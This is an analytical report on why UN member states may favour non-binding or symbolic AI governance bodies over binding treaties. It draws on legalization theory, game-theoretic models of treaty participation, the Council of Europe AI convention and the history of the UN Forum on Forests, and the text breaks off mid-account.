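# Why UN member states may prefer weak or symbolic AI processes to binding ones

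## The UN's AI bodies and what makes an international commitment binding

Since 2024 the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, has passed several resolutions on AI. It has also set up a scientific panel to assess the technology and started a yearly conference where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss how to govern it. None of this obliges a government to do anything about AI, such as license laboratories, report accidents or admit inspectors.

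Governments have accepted duties of that kind elsewhere. They let international inspectors into chemical plants, and they agreed to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer. Why they have not done so for AI is disputed. One explanation is that many governments prefer a weak process, with vague duties, no monitoring and no power to decide. Some may want a symbolic process, which they value mainly because it shows that they are acting, whatever it achieves. Defenders of the UN's approach reply that light bodies are a sensible first step with a technology that nobody yet understands well, and that many states would sign binding rules now if others would join them. The word "binding" has more than one meaning, which matters when judging between these views.

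### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Under the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, the General Assembly may discuss almost any international question, start studies and make recommendations. Each state has one vote. Budgets and a few other important questions need a two-thirds majority, and the rest need a simple majority. The Assembly cannot legislate, so a government can vote for a resolution on AI and then ignore it without breaking any law. According to *Soft law* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, even resolutions of the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, create no legal duties unless the Council adopts them under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace.

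States negotiate and sign a treaty, and those that choose to ratify it take on its duties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe what this commitment entails. A state must carry out the treaty in good faith even where its own law conflicts with it. If it breaks a rule, it is responsible even if no one intended the breach, and an injured state may claim reparation. Failing that, the injured state may retaliate within limits, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions. When a state disregards a nonbinding resolution, other governments can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues leave open how much this difference matters when no court backs the treaty, but they cite the care governments take over wording as evidence that governments think it matters.

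The Assembly does have authority over the UN itself. It can create subsidiary bodies, approve the budget, and set each member's share of the costs. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs of two peacekeeping operations authorized by Assembly resolutions were "Expenses of the Organization" (*Expenses of the United Nations for Peace-Keeping Operations*, 2009). Members must pay their share of such expenses, and a member two years in arrears can lose its vote. The Assembly can therefore require governments to help pay for a UN body that studies AI companies, even though it cannot require them to regulate those companies.

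Resolutions can also matter over time. Lawyers call them soft law, meaning written international commitments that carry political weight but no legal obligation. Such texts may gradually shape what states expect of each other, and some become treaties. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a non-binding Assembly text whose principles states later wrote into a binding covenant on civil and political rights.

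### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues proposed measuring international commitments on three scales, in place of a single line between law and politics.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the state. The strongest form is an unconditional duty, such as the rule that a foreign embassy's archives are inviolable. The weakest is found in texts whose drafters deny any intention to create law, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe. Diplomats can write commitments between these extremes in many ways. Under the UN climate convention, parties must take measures against greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

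Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". Within a country, vague rules work well enough because courts interpret them case by case. Between countries there is usually no court to do this, and a vague rule is often interpreted by the government it was meant to restrain. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, commits its parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it is hard to tell when a party has failed to do so. Abbott and colleagues regard such vagueness as generally "a deliberate choice", not bad drafting. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law gives one reason, which is that vague terms help states reach consensus, though often without creating any legal obligation. It adds that a precise recommendation can have an effect even though it is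 not binding.

Delegation is the authority that states give a third party to apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Courts that issue binding judgments are at the high end of delegation, and bodies that monitor states and publish their findings are near the middle. The lowest level on Abbott and colleagues' scale for rule-making is a "forum for negotiations".

A commitment can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but so general that it required few specific actions. Agenda 21, the environmental programme states adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is long and detailed but not binding.

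None of the scales measures depth, the political science term for how far an agreement makes states change what they would otherwise have done. A treaty can be binding, precise and well policed while requiring only what its members were already doing. Abbott and colleagues left the stringency of rules and compliance with them out of their definition, because otherwise nobody could test whether legal form changes behaviour. A process with a low score may therefore still have an effect, but that effect must come from something other than legal duty.

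### From the advisory body to resolution 79/325

The UN's present AI arrangements began in October 2023, when the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. Its members were 39 experts from 33 countries who served in their personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, based much of its case for UN involvement on the number of countries left out of other AI initiatives. The advisory body examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries, all rich, had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. The advisory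 body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and capacity, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and an AI office inside the UN Secretariat. It also considered an international AI agency but was "not recommending this action currently". It wrote that harder functions such as monitoring, verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks became more acute.

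On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a broad text on internet access, data, online safety and AI. In it, governments committed to creating the panel and the dialogue, but they weakened most of the advisory body's other ideas. The global fund became a request to the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", and the standards exchange became a call for standards organizations to cooperate. For the office, the Assembly asked for a proposal covering digital technology in general. States also agreed to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", a condition much like the one in the climate convention, although the Compact was not binding.

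Negotiating the details took most of another year. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, without a vote (Mishra and Manger 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*).

### The mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes a list of members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Governments may nominate candidates but do not send delegates. The Panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua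 Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and its members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs where its members think them necessary. Non-prescriptive means that the Panel may describe a danger and the evidence for it but may not tell governments what to do about it. Its co-chairs can also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Nothing in the mandate entitles the Panel to information from companies or governments, so it relies on laboratories to share unpublished information voluntarily.

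The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source software and the gap in computing power between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. Because governments do not negotiate the summary, it does not commit any of them, even politically. The first two meetings are in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027. After the second, its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiated result.

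The advisory body had asked for somewhat more. It wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and let states voluntarily share information about AI incidents serious enough to overwhelm a national agency. The Assembly settled on one meeting a year and left out incident sharing. The advisory body also wanted the panel to issue special reports when new risks appeared. The panel may be able to use its thematic briefs for this, depending on how broadly its members interpret their mandate.

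Both bodies are limited to civilian AI. The preamble excludes military uses, as does the Compact. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, raises the problem of technology that has both civilian and military uses. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a weapon, and it is unclear whether an assessment of that model would count as civilian or military.

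The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the two bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The budget is the one area in which the Assembly can bind its members, but it chose not to use that power here. Technology firms may contribute, and Chatham House reports that some experts worry about how their money would affect the bodies' independence. However, the UN was short of funds in 2025, partly because of American cuts, so a small budget would be expected whatever governments thought of the Panel.

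The two bodies may not be permanent either. Their continuation "may be considered and decided upon" at a review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, by which time the Dialogue will have met only twice.

Most of the resolution's operative paragraphs set up the bodies or instruct the Secretary-General, the President of the Assembly, the co-chairs, the candidates and the UN agencies. Only one calls on member states to act, by contributing money voluntarily.

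The table applies Abbott and colleagues' scales to this resolution and related AI instruments, with the Chemical Weapons Convention for comparison. The scores are judgements, and a reader might set some of them slightly higher or lower. Two of the AI instruments come from outside the General Assembly. One is the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) classes it as a political commitment without legal force. The other is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. The convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it once it is in force.

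| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Low | Moderate: many policy areas, few duties that anyone could test | Low: states report on themselves |
| Global Digital Compact, AI section (2024) | Low: political commitments | Low: "promote", "support", "help" | Low: a review meeting |
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | None on how states handle AI | High on how the two bodies work, nil on state conduct | Low: expert reports and a forum |
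| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | High for states that ratify | Low: general principles | Low: a conference of the parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | High | High: listed chemicals, declarations, deadlines for destruction | High for a treaty: permanent inspectors |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of a strongly binding commitment. Its members must declare their stocks and relevant factories, destroy the weapons, and admit inspectors from a permanent organization in The Hague. A member that suspects another of a violation may demand an inspection at short notice. But governments kept control over enforcement and the right to leave. The inspectors establish facts, while the member states decide what to do about a violation, and any party can withdraw on 90 days' notice by invoking its supreme interests.

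The resolution's row helps to explain why informed people describe the same text so differently. Mishra and Manger think the two bodies "stand out for their ambition and design". Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus now the real work begins* offers a reason: UN processes often begin with vague promises and then stall, whereas these two have explicit mandates, timelines and outputs. That is true, but the praise is for precise procedure. Chatham House is also right to call the same bodies "mostly powerless", because it is referring to obligation and delegation.

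### Weak, symbolic and deliberately weak

Chatham House's comment also calls the new arrangements a "symbolic triumph" and "deliberately cautious". It therefore touches on three claims that much writing about the UN treats as one, though each needs different evidence.

We can judge whether a process is weak by reading its mandate, without knowing anyone's intentions. The Panel and the Dialogue are weak in the sense used here because they require almost nothing of governments, monitor nobody and make no decisions that bind states.

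A process is symbolic for a government that would not mind if it achieved nothing. (Chatham House seems to use the word more favorably, to mean that universal agreement on AI was itself an achievement in a bad year for diplomacy.) A weak process is not necessarily symbolic, because a health ministry in a country with few AI specialists might want the Panel's report for its contents, even though the Panel has no powers. Binding treaties can also be symbolic, since a government can ratify a strict one for the praise and never carry it out. Some indication of what a government values is whether it helps fund the process, whether it sends people who know the subject, and whether anything changes at home after a report comes out.

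The claim that governments meant the process to be weak is the hardest of the three to support, because it needs evidence of motive. Diplomats spent months on resolution 79/325 and surely left out inspections on purpose, but the text is compatible with several reasons for doing so. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states often prefer softer arrangements because these have advantages of their own, so a government acting in good faith might choose one. The members of the advisory body took no instructions from governments, and they too proposed a light structure and stopped short of an agency. If independent experts arrived at something close to what the Assembly adopted, the design alone doesn't prove that the Assembly acted in bad faith. The cuts that governments then made to the experts' plan are more suggestive, though a shortage of money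 could account for some of them.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out these soft commitments, even when many companies and civil society groups take part. But governments differ, so it is hard to say what "states" intended. A text that every member can accept without a vote may be what one government wanted and a disappointment to another, and the final wording does not show which governments wanted it. Better evidence includes earlier drafts, who removed the stronger passages, what governments said when a binding option was on offer, and whether they accept inspectors and fixed duties on other subjects.

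## What a binding AI agreement costs a government

A government may reject a binding agreement on AI because it expects to lose by it. Few states have companies that build the most capable AI systems. A rule restraining those companies would hurt the United States and China most and do little direct harm to other states.

### Who pays for restraint

A binding agreement would require a leading state to give up some of its lead on the promise that its rivals were slowing down too. Political scientists often model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do better if both restrain themselves than if neither does, but each does best by cheating while the other keeps its word. The standard remedy is the threat of retaliation. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each side may leave the other's satellites alone because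 the other could shoot down its own in return. The threat works if both sides care enough about their future dealings and notice cheating in time. An attack on a satellite is hard to miss, but a secret training run might go undetected, and if it produced a decisive lead, retaliation could come too late. Experts disagree about how likely such a lead is, but a government that thinks it possible has reason to avoid a binding agreement.

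Inspection would ease that fear, but it could expose commercial and military secrets. Chemical weapons inspectors count containers and take samples. Someone checking a limit on AI training might need to know what thousands of chips in a data centre had been computing, and perhaps to see the code or the finished model. Those are trade secrets, and the same data centre may also do work for the armed forces. A model is also a file, so an inspector able to copy it could leave with technology that a rival wants. This burden falls on states with large data centres and advanced laboratories, while states with neither can vote for intrusive inspection without being inspected themselves.

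Even without inspectors, an agreement has a sovereignty cost, which is the freedom to decide that a government loses when it accepts an outside rule. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, describe this cost in environmental treaties. A specific duty may force a government to change its laws and may limit how it can respond to unforeseen shocks. If it later fails to comply, its reputation suffers. Powerful states have more of this freedom to lose, since they can often get their way without rules. A small state that already depends on technology designed abroad might gain influence from an international rule.

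AI also changes from month to month, while a treaty usually takes years to negotiate and ratify. Diplomats writing a limit on computing power into a treaty would have to guess what that much computing could do by the time the limit applied. Better algorithms might make the limit far too loose. A leading state could then be bound by a useless rule, which could also prevent other states from catching up. Review clauses and technical annexes help, but they leave later decisions to a body that no single government controls.

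AI companies may press governments to reject binding limits. The developers who would lose money under a limit are few, rich and better informed about the subject than most officials, while the people who would benefit are spread across the world and mostly unorganized. The pressure is likely to be strongest in the states whose consent matters most, because the developers are based there. But a company that already takes expensive precautions may support a treaty that makes its foreign competitors take them too.

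A government that agrees to a binding treaty may still fail to get it approved at home. In the United States a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people received 61 votes to 38 and still failed, although its supporters said that American law already met its standards. Presidents can sometimes use an agreement that needs only a simple majority in both houses, as they do for trade, but senators have often insisted on the treaty route for arms control. The Senate requirement also affects other governments, which have to make concessions to American negotiators who cannot promise that the Senate will agree and who can cite the Senate as a reason to ask for more.

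### Barrett's model with ten identical states

A state might think restraint worthwhile and still stay out of a treaty, because it can benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how far this limits what treaties can achieve. No court or police force can compel a state to join, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must prefer staying in to leaving.

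The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about AI. Ten identical states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so lowers its own payoff by 3.5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *z* states restrain their developers, each of them gets *z* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *z*.

A state that restrains itself alone gives up 3.5 and gets back 1, a net loss of 2.5. Restraint carries the same loss whatever the other states do, so without an agreement no state restrains itself and each gets 0. If all ten do, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, for a total of 65, which is the best outcome for the group.

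A ten-member treaty would not last, however. If one state left and the other nine carried on, its payoff would rise from 6.5 to 9. The nine could threaten to drop their own restraint in response, but doing so would reduce each of their payoffs from 5.5 to zero. They would do better to ignore the departure, and the state thinking of leaving knows this. A threatened punishment deters only if the states that must carry it out would not all prefer to forgo it, a requirement Barrett calls collective rationality.

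An agreement among four members can last if they decide jointly. In a group of *k* members, a member that restrains itself loses 3.5, and its restraint brings the members a combined benefit of *k*. Restraint therefore benefits the group only if *k* is greater than 3.5, so the group needs at least four members. With four, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0. Each member therefore does better to stay. An outsider gets 4 without restraining itself. As a fifth member it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.

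An agreement with four members is therefore stable as the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, uses the term, because no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The ten states together gain 26 (0.5 for each of the four members and 4 for each of the six outsiders), or 40 percent of the possible 65. Every member would still rather trade places with an outsider. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) compare this to the game of chicken, in which each player wants someone else to give way.

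Changing the cost of restraint gives a less intuitive result.

| Cost of restraint | Gain per state if all ten restrain | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain under it | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 17 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 26 | 40% |
| 6.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 70% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 100% |

All ten states join only when they gain almost nothing from full cooperation. When the burden of restraint is small compared with its benefits, a small group will continue whether or not others help, so it cannot credibly threaten to stop. All ten stay in when restraint is barely worthwhile, because a single state's departure would end it. Barrett proves more generally that agreements among all of the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

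### What changes when states are unequal

The result assumes that each state restrains itself fully or not at all, that each extra state's restraint is worth the same as the last, and that everyone shares the benefits, including outsiders. It also assumes that members keep their promises and that nobody pays or punishes states outside the treaty. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with non-members and so gives them a reason to join. An AI agreement could try something similar by restricting non-members' access to chips or markets.

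The assumption that states are identical is plainly false for AI, as Barrett says it is for climate change and the ozone layer. Suppose that only two of the ten states have developers to restrain, with the same costs and benefits as before. If both restrain them, each gets 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so they will not do it out of self-interest. The other eight would get 2 each, or 16 in total, and could cover the two states' combined loss of 3 several times over. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) reviews models of unequal countries in which payments, shared technology or trade benefits enlarge the stable group. But the eight would have to agree on who pays, which brings back the free-rider problem, and a great power probably would not give up a military lead for any payment.

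Inequality can also make agreement easier. If the two states with developers valued each act of restraint at 2 instead of 1, each would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 if both showed restraint, and neither could gain by leaving. A treaty between these two states would then achieve as much restraint as a treaty among ten could, so the UN's universal membership would add legitimacy but little further restraint.

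The model also leaves out a central feature of a race, which is that a technological lead belongs to one state and is valuable because others lack it. Lower risk of a worldwide accident, by contrast, is a benefit that everyone shares, as the model requires. What a leading state actually gives up by holding back therefore depends on whether its closest rival holds back too, and adding a hundred states with no AI industry would hardly change it.

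### Bargaining over a treaty that will last

Real governments also disagree about a treaty's terms, whereas identical states would have little to argue about except who joins. Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with bargaining over terms. Several possible treaties would leave everyone better off than no treaty, but the parties rank them differently, and each may hold out or bluff about the least it would accept. The prisoner's dilemma of getting each other to comply begins only after they agree on a text.

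In Fearon's model, a treaty that governments expect to last is easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. A government that cheats risks losing many years of cooperation, but each government also has more to gain by holding out for better terms, since it would benefit from them for longer. Suppose a treaty is worth 1 a year to a government, its preferred wording would add 0.1 a year, and holding out for that wording would delay the treaty by a year. If the treaty will last five years, the better wording is worth 0.5 in total, less than the 1 lost to the delay, so the government should settle. If the treaty will last thirty years, the wording is worth 3, so the government should hold out. (This ignores any preference for earlier benefits.) Every other government can make the same calculation about its own preferred wording.

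Governments negotiating an AI treaty would have plenty to hold out over. A limit on new training runs would favor whoever is ahead when it takes effect, and a limit on chips would favor states with better software. A yearly dialogue with no power to decide gives governments fewer reasons to hold out, since one that dislikes a meeting's summary loses nothing and can try again the next year. An expiry date would also make a binding treaty easier to agree on, but it would weaken the deterrent against cheating, because a cheat would face the consequences for less time.

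### High compliance with shallow treaties

States obey most of the treaties they join, which might suggest that enforcement matters less than this reasoning implies. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes made a similar argument in the 1990s. In a passage Barrett quotes, they noted that treaties rarely authorize sanctions and that states rarely use them.

In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom offered another explanation for governments' good record of compliance. Governments comply without needing to be punished because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. A deeper agreement, which would require difficult changes, would tempt governments to cheat and so would need stronger penalties. Many governments are unable or unwilling to enforce such penalties, so they avoid deeper agreements. One of their examples, which Bernauer and colleagues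 quote, is a plan to protect the Mediterranean. It won consensus by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

Barrett thinks that both sides conflate two problems, breaking a treaty and never joining it. International law has a norm against the first but not the second. Barrett therefore recalculates on the assumption that every member always complies. In cases like the ten-state example, the agreement stays the same size, because the worst a non-compliant member can do is act like a state that has left. A threat strong enough to keep members in is therefore also strong enough to make them comply. Even if governments could be trusted to comply, a deep AI treaty would not be much easier to achieve, because getting the states that matter to sign it is the harder problem.

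### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty's terms avoid most of the costs described above.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each member must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The member declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", and can change its declaration at any time. According to the convention's explanatory report, quoted in Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these measures may be voluntary and need not include a new law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention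 on AI* (2024) criticizes the lack of clarity in these rules, given how much AI the private sector develops and uses.

Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters for advanced AI risks because a company can train and study a dangerous model for months before releasing it. Each member must consider whether certain uses need a ban, but it makes that decision itself. There are no international inspectors. Members report to a conference of the parties, set up their own oversight bodies and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

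Stoyanova compares the published versions of the convention and finds that the first drafts applied to both private and public actors and gave people specific rights, including a right to human review and a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of private actors and most of these rights. It kept the right to know, but the final text no longer words that as a right. Civil society groups blamed the influence of the United States and other non-members of the Council of Europe, but the negotiators kept national positions confidential, so the drafts don't show which countries asked for which changes. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the campaign group CAIDP, reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a narrower security exemption and urged members to apply the convention fully to private actors.

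Even on these terms, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification in October 2026, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. It listed 21 signatories: the Union and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the Union is not a member state. It was therefore not yet in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

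The one ratification, by the European Union, fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. The Union declared that it would apply the convention to private actors through its AI Act, which it had already passed, so it had to change little. The burden of compliance alone does not explain the missing ratifications as easily, because the convention requires so little of anyone. Ratification often takes years, and a parliament has little reason to hurry over a convention that would change little at home. Stoyanova is more hopeful about the text and argues that abstract principles do not necessarily create weaker duties, since they can guide how human rights law develops.

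### The case for soft law under uncertainty

According to Stoyanova, the committee that studied the idea of a convention gave three reasons for choosing a general framework: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept a general text, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The first and third reasons are about the merits of the rules, and even a government that did not want to avoid obligations could agree with them.

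Abbott and Snidal made this argument more broadly in 2000. Governments that do not know how a problem will develop cannot tell how much a precise duty will burden them, or whether it will help. Soft law lets them try an arrangement, learn from it and tighten it later. It is also quicker to negotiate and easier to adapt to countries with different capacities, and it lets states with conflicting interests start cooperating where they agree.

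They also argued that the benefits of hard law outweigh its drawbacks when cooperation would bring large gains and cheating would be both tempting and harmful, because a legal commitment is more believable. Advanced AI seems to meet the conditions for both kinds of law. Uncertainty about the right technical limits favors starting with soft law, but a state that restrained itself while a rival cheated could lose a great deal, which is a reason to want firm commitments.

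Uncertainty about where AI is heading justifies a soft approach to some duties more than others. It is a good reason to avoid fixing a computing threshold in a treaty, but a weaker reason to avoid a duty to report serious AI accidents, because reports would be useful however the technology developed and would reduce the uncertainty. The General Assembly left even voluntary incident sharing out of the Dialogue's mandate. Concern about secrecy or cost would explain that choice better than uncertainty would.

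### Whether monitoring clauses keep countries away

If inspection and enforcement are as burdensome as governments often suggest, treaties that include them should attract fewer members. In 2013, Bernauer and colleagues tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets or a monitoring clause, and how many countries had ratified it by 2006. The number of ratifications ranged from 1 to 180. They then estimated the effect of each feature, controlling for the treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open.

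| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Precise targets deterred countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement clauses did not seem to. The main findings held when the researchers looked separately at rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. They conclude that negotiators "do not necessarily need to water down global treaties" to attract more members. This is evidence against the assumption that any mention of monitoring will drive countries away.

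The finding is uncertain. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range for monitoring from about 22 percent fewer ratifications to 43 percent more, and the range for enforcement is almost the same, so a moderate deterrent effect is still possible. The study also records only whether a clause exists. It counts the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as having enforcement because the protocol relied on a body for implementation, which is far less intrusive than sending inspectors into a laboratory. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that most such clauses may be "little more than nominal", in which case they would not deter governments from ratifying.

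The study is also limited because its sample contains only treaties that governments concluded. Negotiators may have dropped strict inspection to get agreement, or abandoned the talks, and neither would show up in the ratification figures. The researchers accept that the hardest problems may never reach a treaty, and that they probably underestimate how far specific duties deter countries. AI has not reached UN treaty negotiations, and the study provides the least evidence about this early stage.

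Evidence on vague wording is also mixed. Kassab and Zaki studied ratifications of five ozone and climate agreements between 1980 and 2018 and found that countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer ones. The larger study would suggest the opposite, since it found that countries were less likely to ratify agreements with numerical targets. Five agreements are too few to separate the effect of vagueness from that of their other differences. Still, neither study supports the idea that weakening a text always brings in more countries.

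In the bigger study, help for developing countries had the largest effect and was associated with about seven and a half times as many ratifications. For AI, that help might consist of computing power, training and technical staff. It could make binding duties acceptable to many governments that have little AI development to restrain, but it would do much less to persuade the United States or China, which already have all three.

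## What governments gain from a body without powers

The drawbacks of a binding agreement explain why a government might refuse one, but not why it would then help set up a permanent body on the subject and send delegates to it every year. A government that wanted nothing done could let the talks lapse.

In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2019), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov defines an empty institution as a body whose mandate deliberately rules out making or carrying out policy. He thinks governments create such bodies because an organization that cannot act is still politically useful to them.

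### Three reasons to create an empty institution

Dimitrov's evidence came from 21 rounds of negotiations and 44 interviews. Being present matters in this kind of research because, as he explained in an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), campaigners and other observers can usually attend the opening and closing sessions but not the small meetings where the real bargaining happens. He was not a neutral observer, because he has had a formal role in the European Union's delegation to the climate talks since 2009, and the Union wanted strong treaties on both climate and forests.

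One explanation for weak institutions is that opponents of regulation create a harmless body to pre-empt a serious one. When somebody later asks for a treaty, the opponents can reply that an organization already deals with the matter. *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005) calls these "decoy" institutions.

Another motive is to hide a failure. Dimitrov argued in the interview that if years of talks end with nothing, the public and campaign groups will notice and keep up the pressure. A new organization with an impressive name makes the failure harder to see. Governments that wanted a treaty have this motive too, since they also have to explain at home what they achieved.

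The remaining explanation is social pressure, which involves no deception. In the 2005 article, Dimitrov argued that governments follow a norm of environmental multilateralism, an expectation that states will deal with environmental problems together. Under this norm, governments are expected not to abandon a failed initiative. A diplomat may expect nothing from the new body and still vote for it because refusing would look bad.

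These explanations lead to different expectations about who supports the body and when. If governments are pre-empting a treaty, the treaty's opponents should propose the body, probably while a treaty is still possible. If they are hiding a failure, the treaty's supporters and opponents should both accept the body late in the talks. If they are obeying a norm, even states with little interest in the subject should join.

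### How governments created the UN Forum on Forests

At the Rio conference in 1992, governments discussed an international policy on forests but adopted only non-binding principles and a chapter of Agenda 21. From 1995 to 1997, a UN panel on forests produced about 140 proposals but could not agree on whether to start negotiating a treaty. The General Assembly replaced it with another temporary body, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, whose fourth and last session opened in New York on 31 January 2000.

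Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests (IFF-4)* (2000), a report by an independent service covering environmental talks, records what each government asked for in the open meetings. Rich and poor countries were on both sides of the debate over a forest treaty. Canada, Switzerland, Russia, Malaysia and Turkey were among those that wanted one. The European Union had supported a treaty but was willing to consider other forms. The United States wanted a non-binding arrangement, India opposed a treaty, and Brazil said there was no consensus for one.

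In the podcast interview, Dimitrov described the United States and Brazil as the core of the coalition against a treaty. He said that after the talks stalled, the American delegation praised the value of forests at length and proposed a permanent forum for non-binding discussions. He recalled, "Everybody else was against this."

Records from the time show that many governments besides the United States wanted a permanent body. Australia also proposed a permanent, non-binding arrangement. India, Brazil and Colombia each asked for a permanent body of some kind, as did the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiated together with China. African environment ministers preferred a new permanent forum to a treaty without funding. The European Union also wanted a permanent institution, though one that would monitor what governments did. The United States may have been the most skilful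 advocate of a forum, but some of the others had reasons unrelated to blocking a treaty.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Photos and RealAudio of 4 February* (2000) summarizes a draft that the two co-chairs presented that day. It proposed a UN Forest Council that would monitor progress and coordinate and develop policy. The European Union complained that the draft left out a treaty. Canada suggested that the council carry out the proposals governments had already agreed on while a separate committee negotiated a convention. New Zealand wanted a lighter structure and thought that treaty talks would get in the way of practical work.

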